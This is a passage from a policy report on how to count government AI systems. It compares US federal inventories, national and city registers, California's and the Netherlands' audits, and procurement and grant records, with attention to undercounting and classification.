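| High-impact in 2025 | 445 |

The 21 newly high-impact uses include eight whose 2024 classification was blank or unusable. The 196 unmatched uses make up 44 per cent of the 2025 high-impact total. Applying the 84 per cent rate to the 2024 list would have given an estimate of about 294 high-impact uses, a third fewer than agencies reported. The estimate would have been wrong because the list changed, even though agencies classified the uses that stayed on it fairly consistently.

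### How the researchers matched the entries

This tracing is difficult because the 2024 file has no identification numbers and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack them. Das and colleagues therefore compared entries within each agency, mainly by title. They found 1,162 pairs whose titles were the same after minor clean-up, or where one long title began with the other.

For the remaining entries, a program gave each possible pair a similarity score based on the title (72 per cent of the score), the description (20 per cent) and the bureau (8 per cent). It then used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs items one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. The study's first author reviewed the 186 pairs that scored high enough, accepted 170 and rejected 16. He accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, with a score of 0.51 out of 1, but rejected "Climate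 Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

One person made these decisions, and there is no set of known matches to test them against. False matches are probably rare, since most pairs have the same title. Missed matches are a bigger concern because agencies can rename, merge or split a use. The 1,332 pairs cover 62 per cent of the 2024 entries and 37 per cent of the 2025 entries. Das and colleagues do not assume that an unmatched entry is new or discontinued.

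The 79 unmatched uses on the 2024 list could change the 84 per cent result. The share of all 351 flagged uses that agencies kept in the strictest category would be 65 per cent if none of the unmatched uses stayed there and 87 per cent if all of them did. The true rate could be closer to 65 per cent if agencies tended to rename or restructure the uses they reclassified.

Brookings matched the two inventories by agency and name and got nearly the same rate as Das and colleagues, so their fuzzier matching did not produce the result. In the smaller Brookings set, 175 of 207 flagged uses (85 per cent) became high-impact. But both studies rely on titles, so their agreement is little evidence about uses that agencies renamed too heavily to match.

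### Reasons for leaving the category

An agency must give a written justification when it presumes a use is high-impact and then decides it is not, but not when it moves a use directly from rights-impacting to not high-impact. Agencies moved 28 uses this way and gave no explanation for 18 of them, including all those moved by the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The written justifications often contain little reasoning. Agencies gave a reason for 109 of the 110 uses in the 2025 inventory's presumed but not high-impact category, but Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among them. All 32 Justice Department entries had the same sentence, which mostly restated the legal definition in the negative. One of these entries was LexisNexis Accurint, which the department moved out of the rights-impacting category even though it described the system's outputs identically in both years.

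Some other justifications give a reason, though not always a convincing one. Homeland Security wrote that investigators could use one tool's results only as leads, but did not explain how much weight analysts give to a match. It exempted facial matching at airline check-in because travellers can decline it. The Energy Department wrote that several uses were still in development and that it had not determined their impact, which is a reason to postpone the decision rather than conclude that the impact is low.

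Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this makes the category "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it is hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when a person uses its output to make a decision. She thought it would be much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

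PATTERN, a tool that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, shows how difficult the test is to apply. The 2024 inventory listed it twice, both times as rights-impacting. The 2025 inventory also had two entries for it, both describing the output as a recidivism risk score, but the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

The offices may use the scores differently, and one tool can have both a serious use and a harmless one. But the Bureau of Prisons runs the prisons, while the Office of Justice Programs mainly funds research and local justice programmes, so one would expect the Bureau, rather than the Office, to have the more serious use. Both offices listed PATTERN as AI but disagree about how much its score matters to the decision, and the inventory no longer includes a question about how far an AI tool can act without a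 person.

PATTERN also shows that the count depends on whether one counts tools or use cases. It has two entries, only one of them high-impact. A count of high-impact tools includes PATTERN once, while a count of high-impact use cases leaves out the entry from the agency that holds the prisoners.

### What a legislator could take from the 445 high-impact uses

The inventory is most useful as a list of individual AI uses. A legislative committee can look up the 445 high-impact uses, ask the agencies about particular ones, and check whether a draft definition covers the tools that prompted the bill. The total includes only uses that civilian agencies themselves consider high-impact, at any stage from planning to retirement.

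Only about half of the 445 high-impact uses were fully deployed. Das and colleagues report that 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9 per cent, had no answer to a question about potential impacts, which implies a total of about 227. For a rule that applies only to tools in full operation, 227 is a better starting point than 445. For a rule that also covers pilots, the starting point would be between the two, because agencies already use those tools on a limited scale.

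The total also depends heavily on a few agencies' decisions. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, and these made up more than half of its own entries. The health department, which has the largest inventory, flagged only 4 of its 271 uses in 2024 and again reported a very small share in 2025. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, which explains some of the difference, but identical tools can receive different labels. Veterans Affairs listed two sets of Vivid ultrasound machines with the same output and classified only one as high-impact.

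The percentage is even less reliable than the count. The flagged share fell from 16.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.3 per cent in 2025, but a change in NASA's reporting accounts for about a third of the drop. NASA added 407 entries and has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the share fell from 16.6 to 13.9 per cent. The overall drop therefore overstates any shift towards less serious uses of AI.

If a bill covers every use on the government's list of presumed high-impact uses and lets no agency exempt itself, the count should include the 110 exempted uses, for a total of 555. Replacing the "principal basis" test with a broader one, such as Colorado's requirement that an output "materially influence" the decision, would probably bring in many tools that sort cases for staff. The Social Security Administration, for example, uses a model to pick out disability claims that staff can probably approve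 quickly. Das and colleagues found that agencies classified almost half of such sorting tools as high-impact. For the others, a person still makes the final decision, but the tool influences which cases get close attention.

An analyst could estimate how many more uses a broader test would cover by drawing a random sample from the roughly 3,050 entries outside the two high-impact categories and classifying the sampled entries under the bill's text. If 5 per cent of the sample qualified, the estimate would be about 150 more uses. Some entries may be described too briefly to classify, so the analyst would need to ask the agencies about them.

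The inventory is a weaker guide to what a rule would cost. A rule costs less if agencies already test and monitor their high-impact tools, but Brookings found that the inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the deployed ones. A blank answer could mean the agency has no safeguard or that it did not fill in the form. Some information has also disappeared. In 2024 Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and age among the factors used, but in 2025 it left those questions blank.

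The number of entries also doesn't show how many products or people a rule would affect. Government Executive counted 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, so one supplier's product can account for many entries. A benefits model that screens every claimant in the country is still only one entry.

The list also changes between annual releases. Homeland Security retired four uses in July 2026, including Hurricane Score, a risk score it had used in immigration case management. After the April deadline, Veterans Affairs completed its answers on safeguards for most of its high-impact uses and moved the others into categories that do not require them. An analyst should record the date of the file and check the agencies' websites for later versions.

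The law allows the inventory's largest omissions. None of the 445 uses come from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, or belong to a national security system. The inventory also excludes Congress, the federal courts, state governments and private companies. It therefore can't provide a count of the systems that a bill on private-sector hiring tools or credit scores would cover, though it does contain examples of how organisations apply a definition to their own software.

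## State, city and national registers, and what checks on them found

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched some of the first public AI registers in 2020. A 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI, which Das and colleagues cite, found 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide. Like the US federal inventory, many of these lists rely on public bodies to report their own systems. In several places, journalists, auditors or researchers have compared the official list with other evidence, and each time they found tools missing from the list. Some were missing because of poor reporting, and others because the list and the other evidence covered different things.

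### What registers in 72 countries count

In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They found 17 national lists, left out the three from Australia, China and India because they could not obtain the underlying data, and added two international collections. That makes 16 sources, but the paper reports 17.

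The number of records is not the number of AI systems that governments use, because some sources list systems, others list applications or use cases, and one system can appear in two sources. The United States supplied 3,611 of the records and the Netherlands 1,507, together 61 per cent of the total (calculated from the published counts). Mexico has 119 and Uruguay 28. The Dutch register accepts algorithms of any kind and is also open to local authorities, so having 13 times as many records as Mexico does not necessarily mean that the Dutch government uses 13 times as much AI.

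The lists also mix systems at different stages. Of the Dutch entries with a known stage, 91 per cent are in operation. In Colombia, 65.5 per cent of entries are in development, so a rule on existing systems would not yet cover most of them, whatever its wording. Singapore's source is a catalogue of technologies on offer, and one university supplied nearly half of it.

Few governments require agencies to report their uses of AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 36 countries and found that 35 used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a mandatory repository of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one. A short national list may therefore mean that a government uses little AI or that its agencies chose not to contribute.

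Most registers also lack the information an analyst needs to apply a rule's use test. Das and Guha looked for 23 types of information, such as a system's purpose and the role of human staff. Only the Dutch and US registers have fields for risks, and only the US register has one for how people can appeal, but US agencies filled in an average of 55 per cent of the fields.

### Two lists of the same country

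Das and Guha also compared national registers with the international collections. The larger collection, Public Sector Tech Watch, covers public bodies across Europe. They generated 490 possible matches from titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, then checked them by hand and accepted 81. Nearly all the accepted matches were in four countries.

| Country | Entries in national register | Entries in Public Sector Tech Watch | Entries in both |
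|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |

The two UK lists are almost the same length but have only six entries in common. Together they contain 262 distinct entries, of which the official register has about half. More than 99 per cent of the fields in the official entries are filled in, but this figure does not measure how many tools are missing from the register.

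These figures do not show why the UK lists differ. Some public bodies may have had no duty to publish, some may have read the definition narrowly, and some may have withheld tools or not known about them. Das and Guha caution that lists can have a low overlap because they use different definitions or cover different institutions, and that neither list is the correct one. They may also have missed matches where the two lists name a system differently or describe it in different detail. These problems affect any attempt to use the overlap to estimate how many systems are missing from both lists.

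The Dutch register is by far the longest of the four, yet only 5 per cent of Tech Watch's Dutch entries have a match in it. This may be partly because 41 per cent of Tech Watch's entries across Europe are pilots.

### California's zero

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) presents the state's first inventory. A 2023 law requires state agencies to report automated systems that assist or replace human decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect". The department asked 204 agencies; 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

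The law's technology test can hardly be the cause, since it uses almost the same broad wording as New York City's hiring law. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers California's government, pointed to two agencies whose tools seemed to qualify. The corrections department scores most prisoners on their risk of reoffending and uses a product called COMPAS. The employment department had used software from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claims for fraud. Over Christmas 2020, the department paused payments to 1.1 million people, and a state analysis later found that about 600,000 of their claims were legitimate.

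Jonathan Porat, chief technology officer of the California Department of Technology, told CalMatters that the department knew only what agencies reported and that it was up to the agencies to interpret the law. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for agencies refers those that need help with the law to their own lawyers. The employment department would not say whether it still used the fraud scores, because that information could help criminals.

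Critics found the count of zero hard to believe. Deirdre Mulligan, a law and technology scholar at Berkeley, called it surprising because tools that assign risk scores are so common and the law explicitly mentions scores. Others noted that legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's high-risk algorithms under a separate bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat could not fully explain the contradiction, but suggested that agencies might be considering systems for the future. That only partly explains it, because the inventory law also covers systems that an agency has proposed to use, develop or buy.

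A year later the answer changed. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use:

- COMPAS, which the corrections department uses to plan prisoners' rehabilitation
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts reoffending from age, gender and criminal history
- a parole system that recommends sanctions and whether to discharge someone from parole
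- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in exams at California State University
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays, also at the university
- the Thomson Reuters fraud tool at the employment department.

Some of these systems are old. California has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The parole system calculates its discharge recommendation by combining scores for housing, employment and other factors, much like the points spreadsheet that ranks job applicants. The corrections and employment departments, which account for four of the six systems, had both replied to the first survey, so the 97 per cent response rate did not show how complete the inventory was.

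The corrections tools were probably left out mainly because of a narrow reading of the definition. Ignorance is unlikely, because the department trains staff to use the tools and state regulations require all three. An analyst could have found them in 2024 by reading those regulations. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when the omitted system is a feature inside a larger product, such as Turnitin's detector.

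The employment department may have left out its fraud tool partly to keep it secret, but the tool appears by name in the later inventory, with criminal records and phone location listed among the data it uses. This suggests the department could have reported the tool in the first year without revealing how to evade it.

### Who got a second look

According to KPBS, the technology department attributed the higher count to evaluating agencies' responses more thoroughly, including by meeting with them. But the 2026 inventory describes follow-up interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. The department could use these interviews to confirm or remove a reported system, but not to find one at an agency that had reported none. The department also let agencies submit late reports, which could have added missing systems, and the press coverage may have prompted some agencies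 to reconsider.

Six agencies withdrew their reports of a total of seven systems, mostly with good reason. The California Science Center had reported security software whose automated features were switched off, and the transport department had reported two tools for general traffic research that made no decisions about individuals. If every withdrawal was correct, almost half of the 15 systems that agencies reported at some point should not have been reported. Self-reported lists can therefore wrongly include systems as well as omit them.

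The new count still depends on how agencies interpret the law. The California Department of Technology notes that the law's six areas of impact (housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice) do not include tax, so an agency might conclude that it need not report a tool that selects taxpayers for audit. But the law introduces the six areas with "including", so the list may not be exhaustive, and the inventory contains systems outside it, for unemployment benefits and cannabis packaging.

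Other bodies are missing because the law does not require them to report. It excludes the courts, the legislature and the University of California, and does not apply to local governments. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reports that courts in two counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders. San Jose and San Francisco have recently published their own inventories, and CalMatters is compiling one for state and local agencies.

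KPBS also lists the state's AI assistant for staff and the state university's ChatGPT contract as missing from the inventory. These omissions are easier to defend, because the law covers a general chatbot only if it produces a simplified output that helps decide something about a person. The contract alone does not establish that the law applies. The state university did report a customised chatbot that one campus had tried using to check whether job applicants met minimum requirements.

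### The Dutch survey of 433 systems

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems. They listed 433, of which 22 (5 per cent) were in the public Algorithm Register.

That percentage exaggerates how incomplete the register was for systems in use, because only 120 of the 433 were in use. Another 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register contained 18 per cent of the systems in use (calculated from the court's figures), which is still low but more than three times the published share.

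The register's size would not have revealed the problem. It had 675 entries in January 2025, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties). That is more than the 433 systems in the court's survey, but most entries were for other algorithms or other public bodies.

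The government gave its explanation in Ergin and Szabó's *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2025), a set of written answers to a member of parliament. State Secretary Szabó wrote that agencies need not register some AI systems, such as experiments that don't affect citizens or businesses. He added that finding, assessing and registering systems takes time and staff. Ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

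Both reasons are plausible, but only the second points to an error in the register: a fraud model that nobody has had time to register should be there, while an experiment that agencies need not register can be left out. In July 2025 the Dutch justice ministry had published three high-risk AI systems and had seven left to publish (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). It had also published 11 other algorithms with a significant impact and had 11 left. The ministry already knew about these 18 missing systems, so neither a narrow definition nor ignorance can explain their absence.

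In other cases, systems go unreported because officials do not know they have them. Of the 287 systems that were in use or under test, organisations had bought 83 from outside suppliers, sometimes as part of other software. One organisation told the auditors that IT systems increasingly contain AI, and that it could realistically acquire some without knowing. A clearer survey definition would not help officials report AI they do not know about.

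Local government probably has larger gaps. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) finds that local and regional authorities use most of the AI systems in the public sector, and that municipalities have limited oversight of theirs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, notes that smaller public bodies fall behind more often because they have little capacity to manage new technology. A national estimate based on the 70 central organisations would therefore miss the larger, less well documented part of the public sector.

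### How far the Dutch survey was independent

The Court of Audit chose the organisations and wrote the questions, but the organisations compiled the list of 433 systems themselves. The auditors contacted those that had left fields blank, but did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. The true number of AI systems could therefore be higher, and the 5 per cent comes from comparing one self-reported list with another.

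The survey also left out military and national security systems and simple rule-based systems, such as a decision tree that applies the law on benefits. This choice matters at the tax office, which had no algorithms in the register's category for high-risk AI and 84 in the category for other algorithms with an impact on people, according to a letter from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). A rule limited to high-risk AI would cover none of the 84 if the office classified them correctly, but one as broad as Colorado's could cover many of them if it applied to public bodies.

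The survey is also one of the few sources for the high-risk share among systems in use or being tested. Organisations classified 30 of the 287 systems, or 10 per cent, as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and did not know the class of another 42. If all 42 were high-risk, the share would be 25 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is in the middle of the European Commission's range of 5 to 15 per cent, but it rests on provisional judgements by the bodies that would have to comply. Three organisations classified their fingerprint-comparison systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. All three could be right if they use the systems for different purposes.

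The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, warns that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower class to avoid the Act's strict requirements. Szabó rejected this concern, arguing that regulators would be able to penalise organisations for wrong classifications. The 2026 amendment has weakened his argument for now by postponing the high-risk duties. The court did not show that anyone had deliberately chosen a lower class. One organisation said it had provisionally put its simpler systems in the minimal class and expected some classifications to change.

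### New South Wales

The NSW Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales, published *A map of automated decision-making in the public sector* in 2024. No official register existed, so the Ombudsman and university researchers surveyed state agencies and local councils and searched public documents.

Public bodies in New South Wales reported 275 tools, but only about a quarter of the 439 bodies took part, according to Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024). The researchers found another 702 possible tools. If all 702 were real and distinct, the 275 reported tools would be 28 per cent of a total of 977. If only a quarter of the 702 were, the reported tools would be 61 per cent of the total. To narrow this range, researchers would have to contact the agencies about a random sample of the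 702.

The survey's total combines existing systems with tools that agencies planned to introduce within three years. It could also include systems that are not AI, such as a rule engine from the 1990s, because the Ombudsman defined automated decision-making to include any "fully or partially automated technical system" that public bodies use in decision-making.

The survey was voluntary, and most of the 439 bodies did not answer. According to IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive*, 46 of the 77 state bodies that replied were using or planning to use automated decision-making. The bodies that did not reply may have less automation, and so less reason to answer, or they may have more but be reluctant to discuss it. In either case, it would be wrong to multiply the 275 by four to allow for the missing three-quarters. FST, a trade news site, reports that the Ombudsman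 was concerned that bodies had no obligation to tell the public about such tools. A legal duty to do so would probably have raised the response rate, and it would also have reduced the bias from non-response, which is hard to correct.

### What a reported zero is worth

An agency that reports no systems may have none, or it may have read the definition narrowly, overlooked a feature in software it bought, or decided to keep a tool secret. Its report is useful evidence only if agencies with covered systems usually report them.

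Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all agencies have at least one covered system, that 80 per cent of those agencies report none, and that agencies without a system always report none. Of 100 agencies, 90 would then report zero, and 40 of those would have a system. A report of zero should therefore lower the probability that an agency has a system only from 50 to 44 per cent. If just 10 per cent of the agencies with a system failed to report it, a report of zero would lower the probability to 9 per cent.

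All 198 agencies in California's first inventory reported having no systems that met its definition. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests, because they could all have made the same mistake. They used the same definition, interpreted it without central guidance, and faced no check on their answers. A legislature that relied on the reported zero would have budgeted nothing for compliance with a new rule on these systems.

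A reported zero also applies only to the category being counted. The Dutch tax office's zero may be accurate for high-risk AI, but it would be badly misleading as a count of software that affects taxpayers. An analyst should compare the register's definition with the proposed rule's before using any zero.

### What a duty to report and an audit add

A legal duty to report mainly reduces non-response. It would have helped in New South Wales, but California's agencies already had such a duty and almost all replied. To prevent agencies from reading the requirement narrowly, a government also has to decide borderline cases centrally and publish them as examples. California's guidance now includes as examples a system that recommends whether to approve benefits and one that ranks job applications. The government can require suppliers to declare any AI in the software it buys. Agencies could report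 sensitive tools in confidence to an auditor, who would publish only a total.

The Dutch interior ministry decided in September 2025 not to make the Algorithm Register legally mandatory for the time being. The register had grown to 1,000 entries, and the ministry expected auditable standards and agreements between public bodies to improve it further. Das and Guha found 1,507 entries in 2026, which suggests that a voluntary register can grow quickly but does not show that it is complete. Reporting also takes work, and one organisation told the Court of Audit that its developers spent so much time on accountability that it could be paralysing.

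The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations also asked the central government's internal auditors to test whether the register's entries are complete and of good quality. Unlike the reviews of the US federal inventory, the test could measure how many systems agencies leave out, if the auditors also search the contracts, regulations and software of agencies that reported nothing.

Auditors would not have to examine every agency. In California's second inventory, 175 agencies submitted a survey and four had a system listed, leaving 171 with none listed. If auditors searched 30 of the 171, chosen at random, and found a covered system at three of them, the best estimate would be that about 17 of the 171 have one. If they found none, as many as 14 of the 171 could still have one, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The state would then have an upper limit on the number of agencies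 that had missed a system, which neither of its inventories provides.

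## Procurement files and other administrative records

Governments record what they buy, whom they pay and what personal data they hold, whether or not anyone thinks of the software involved as AI. An analyst can therefore search these records for systems that agencies left off a register. Zou (2026) did this for New York State in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*. The state's first AI inventory listed 19 programs, reported by 13 of roughly 100 agencies. State contract records showed that the State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring product, but the inventory included only the homeland security department's use.

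The contract does not show that the police broke the reporting rules, because agencies could ask to keep a tool off the public list for safety or privacy reasons. Neither the police nor the state's technology office would say whether the police had reported anything. The police also say they use Dataminr only for notifications, not for criminal investigations. A contract shows that an agency can use a product, but the analyst still has to find out what the agency does with it.

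### From contracts to systems

An analyst can turn a file of contracts into a list of systems in four steps:

1. Search the text for technical terms such as "machine learning", and for functions such as "risk score" or "facial recognition".
2. Search for suppliers and products already known to involve AI.
3. Use the product codes that governments attach to contracts to find the remaining software purchases. These codes separate software from furniture, but they rarely separate AI from other software.
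4. Read each contract's statement of work, which sets out what the supplier must deliver, and apply the rule's definition to it.

Searching by supplier finds contracts that never mention AI, but it also finds irrelevant ones. In 2022 a US government watchdog counted more than 20 federal contracts, worth over $7 million, with companies that specialised in facial recognition or had awards related to it. A company that specialises in facial recognition can also sell ordinary cameras or maintenance. Searching for a product name is more precise. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a collection of procurement records in which the Chinese military explicitly requests tools based on DeepSeek, a language model developed in China. A search for "DeepSeek" would miss any notice that describes the task and leaves the choice of model to the supplier.

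Some contracts mention AI but are not for AI systems, such as those that pay for a course about AI or forbid the supplier to use it. Others are for AI systems but describe them only with terms such as "case prioritisation" or "video analytics". The statement of work does not always make clear whether the product uses AI. A contract for "automated invoice processing" could involve a trained model or a script that copies figures between two programs, and the US federal definition of AI excludes the script.

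To correct for both errors, the analyst has to read the contracts the search found and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a state has 5,600 software contracts. A search finds 600, and the analyst concludes that 390 of them deliver AI. The analyst then reads 200 of the other 5,000 and finds AI in six, or 3 per cent, which implies that another 150 contracts deliver AI, for a total of 540. With a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 6 per cent, so the total could be between about 440 and 690.

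To count systems from procurement files, the analyst has to group the contracts by product and by the body that uses it. An agency that renews a licence every year has five contracts for one system after five years, while a single agreement with a large supplier may include dozens of products. The search also has to go back far enough to find old systems. New York's motor vehicle department has used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010, and the state's inventory omits it. A contract file that starts in 2020 would contain at most a renewal or a maintenance payment for that system.

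Even a perfect search of contracts would miss software that an agency wrote itself. Among entries in the 2025 federal inventory that had to say who developed the system, Das and colleagues found that agencies had developed 34 per cent in-house, contractors had developed 37 per cent, and the two had worked together on 26 per cent. An analyst could therefore find at most about 63 per cent of these uses through contracts, plus any in-house tools that run on a purchased service.

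### The two errors in federal grant notices

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, ran a search of this kind on grants. A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity, in which a US federal agency invites applications and states what the money is for. The researchers collected the full text of 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies, and searched them for 13 terms from federal AI guidance. They read the 633 notices that contained at least one term and discarded 226 (36 per cent), including some in which the term appeared only in a standard appendix.

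Of the 633 grant notices that the search found, 407 were kept, and only 60 of those had the creation or use of an AI tool among their main outcomes. In the rest, the agency wanted research (124), wanted education or training (108), encouraged partnerships with business (six), or suggested AI as one way to reach the grant's goal (109). An analyst who treated all 633 matches as future AI systems would have overstated the number of notices for such systems more than tenfold, unless many of the grantees who received only a suggestion to use AI followed it.

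The researchers then searched the short summaries of the 407 notices on the government's grants website. Only 68 contained one of the terms, so searching summaries alone would have missed five out of six notices. Public contract databases often contain little more than a short description too, so searching one could miss a similar proportion. The full-text search also missed some notices, because the list of terms left out some, such as "facial recognition", and because many agencies had not attached the full text. Bateyko and Levy read only the notices that matched, so their figures do not show how many relevant notices used other words.

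Administrative records can omit AI altogether. The US housing department (HUD) gave public housing officials a grant to fight crime, which they could spend on security cameras. Some used the cameras' facial recognition features to track tenants, and some used recordings to justify evictions. The grant rules did not forbid this, and HUD's spending records contain no mention of the cameras or facial recognition. HUD later banned automated surveillance in future grants.

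Spending records were also incomplete for programmes whose notices did mention AI. The researchers looked up the payments under 55 programme listings for 2024 and found no AI term in the records of 19. They describe this as a third of spending records, but it is a third of the listings, and the share of individual payments that do not mention AI could be much higher. Some records may lack an AI term because the grantee did not use AI.

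These systems are generally outside the federal inventory because the agency that pays for them does not use them. The agency may not know about them either, since only nine of the 407 notices set a condition or review criterion specific to AI. New York has the same gap at state level. Its criminal justice agency runs a grant programme that pays for local police technology, including AI-powered licence plate readers, and received $75 million in new funding in July 2026. The agency told Zou that it does not track grant recipients' use of AI. An analyst would have to ask the police forces or search their purchase records.

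### How cities acquire AI

Contract searches work best when a government buys AI through a formal tender. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found that cities often acquire AI without one. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly in technology departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so nearly all the AI they used came from outside.

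A formal tender leaves plenty of documents to search, because the city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract. But staff can also get AI tools without a tender. City rules let them buy cheap products with a purchasing card, and one city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Staff also use free tools, accept donations and "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have already negotiated. Some cities have no central record of what they buy.

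| How the AI arrives | Record to look for | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tender | Tender documents, bids, contract | Later changes to the product |
| Piggyback contract | Another government's tender, local order | Description of the local use |
| Purchasing card | Card statement with seller and amount | Product and purpose |
| Free tool or trial | Software logs, if the organisation keeps them | Purpose, and any use on private devices |
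| Donation | Agreement, if there is one | A price, so payment files omit it |
| Update to existing software | Supplier's release notes | Whether anyone switched the feature on |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. This is plausible, but they base it on interviews rather than a count of purchases, so it cannot show how much to adjust the count from a contract search. They also recruited cities through personal contacts and referrals, and ten of the 19 employees interviewed worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents. How much a contract search misses also depends on each city's rules. One of the seven cities sent even donated products through a central review, while another let its police and schools buy technology without consulting the IT department.

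Price is a poor guide to what a system does. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. A reporting threshold based on cost would leave that system out and include an expensive program for scheduling road repairs. It would also rightly exclude many cheap tools that don't matter to a rule on serious decisions, such as a $20 subscription that an employee may be using only to draft emails.

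Contract files can undercount deployments when agencies share a platform. If a state buys one chatbot platform and 30 counties use it, the file lists one buyer and one product, but there are 30 deployments, possibly with different purposes. The same happens with piggyback contracts if the analyst has only the original tender.

### Asking the supplier

Suppliers know more than buyers about what their software contains. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page traces the coalition's origin to suppliers' reluctance to share this information. San José's staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. The coalition reports that it had over 850 member agencies by August 2025.

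The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* is a form on which suppliers describe a system's purpose, intended domain and training data, among other things. A supplier whose product performs several functions has to list each one and describe the default setting of any feature that customers can configure. An analyst could use these answers to identify possible use cases within a single product, which is rarely possible from a contract.

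The coalition has also planned a registry in which suppliers submit fact sheets and agencies report which products they have used. If suppliers and agencies took part fully, the registry would show how many products there are and how many agencies use each one.

However, the form is voluntary, and city employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers often refused to complete it, claiming that the information was their intellectual property. Cities that accept a supplier's standard terms, as they do for most cheap products, may never ask for the form. A supplier that completes it can describe what the product is for, but not how each customer uses it. A government that wants complete answers could refuse to buy without a completed form. One city in the study rejected a product because its supplier called basic performance information "proprietary", but in other cities the staff who reviewed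 AI had no power to stop a purchase.

Governments can also identify some AI systems themselves. The City of San José has a checklist of questions for identifying AI in the technology it buys. The checklist depends less on whether a supplier calls its product AI, but it works only when the city is buying something.

### AI that arrives in an update

The largest gap in contract records is probably AI that suppliers add to software their customers already have. An organisation that bought an office suite in 2019 may now have a writing assistant in it, although its contract was for email and spreadsheets. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, for example, describes the integration of Google's Gemini model into the agency's email, documents and spreadsheets. Many other organisations have no duty to report such changes, and some may not notice them.

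Even organisations that notice AI features in their software cannot always refuse them. Six of the 19 city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had difficulty disabling AI features in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but giving up a payroll system would be harder.

The US federal government has partly addressed this gap by asking agencies about commercial AI in a separate file. In 2024 agencies had to state whether each entry in their main inventory was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025 they reported in the separate file whether they used commercial AI for any of 20 tasks. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and that 87 per cent used commercial AI to summarise long reports,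 up from 39 per cent a year earlier. Some of that rise probably comes from the new format, because an agency could now answer "yes" once instead of listing individual uses.

The commercial file shows that Copilot is widespread, but not how many of its uses a rule would cover. It doesn't record what data staff enter, who checks the output, or what each office uses the assistant for. Most rules on high-risk AI would not cover summarising a long report for a meeting, but a hiring rule could apply if a manager used Copilot to summarise and rank job applications.

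The rules require agencies to list each high-impact use of a commercial product individually, but agencies can list only the uses they know about. A manager who pastes applications into an office assistant may not think of this as a new use of AI. An agency could ask a random sample of staff what they use the assistant for. Licence counts would then help to scale up the answers, but on their own they show only how many people have access.

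A software update can also change coverage quickly. If a supplier adds candidate ranking to a personnel package that 300 employers use, up to 300 deployments could fall under a hiring rule without any new contracts. To find them, an analyst has to start with a list of installed software, check suppliers' current documentation for features that score or rank people, and ask a sample of administrators which features are switched on.

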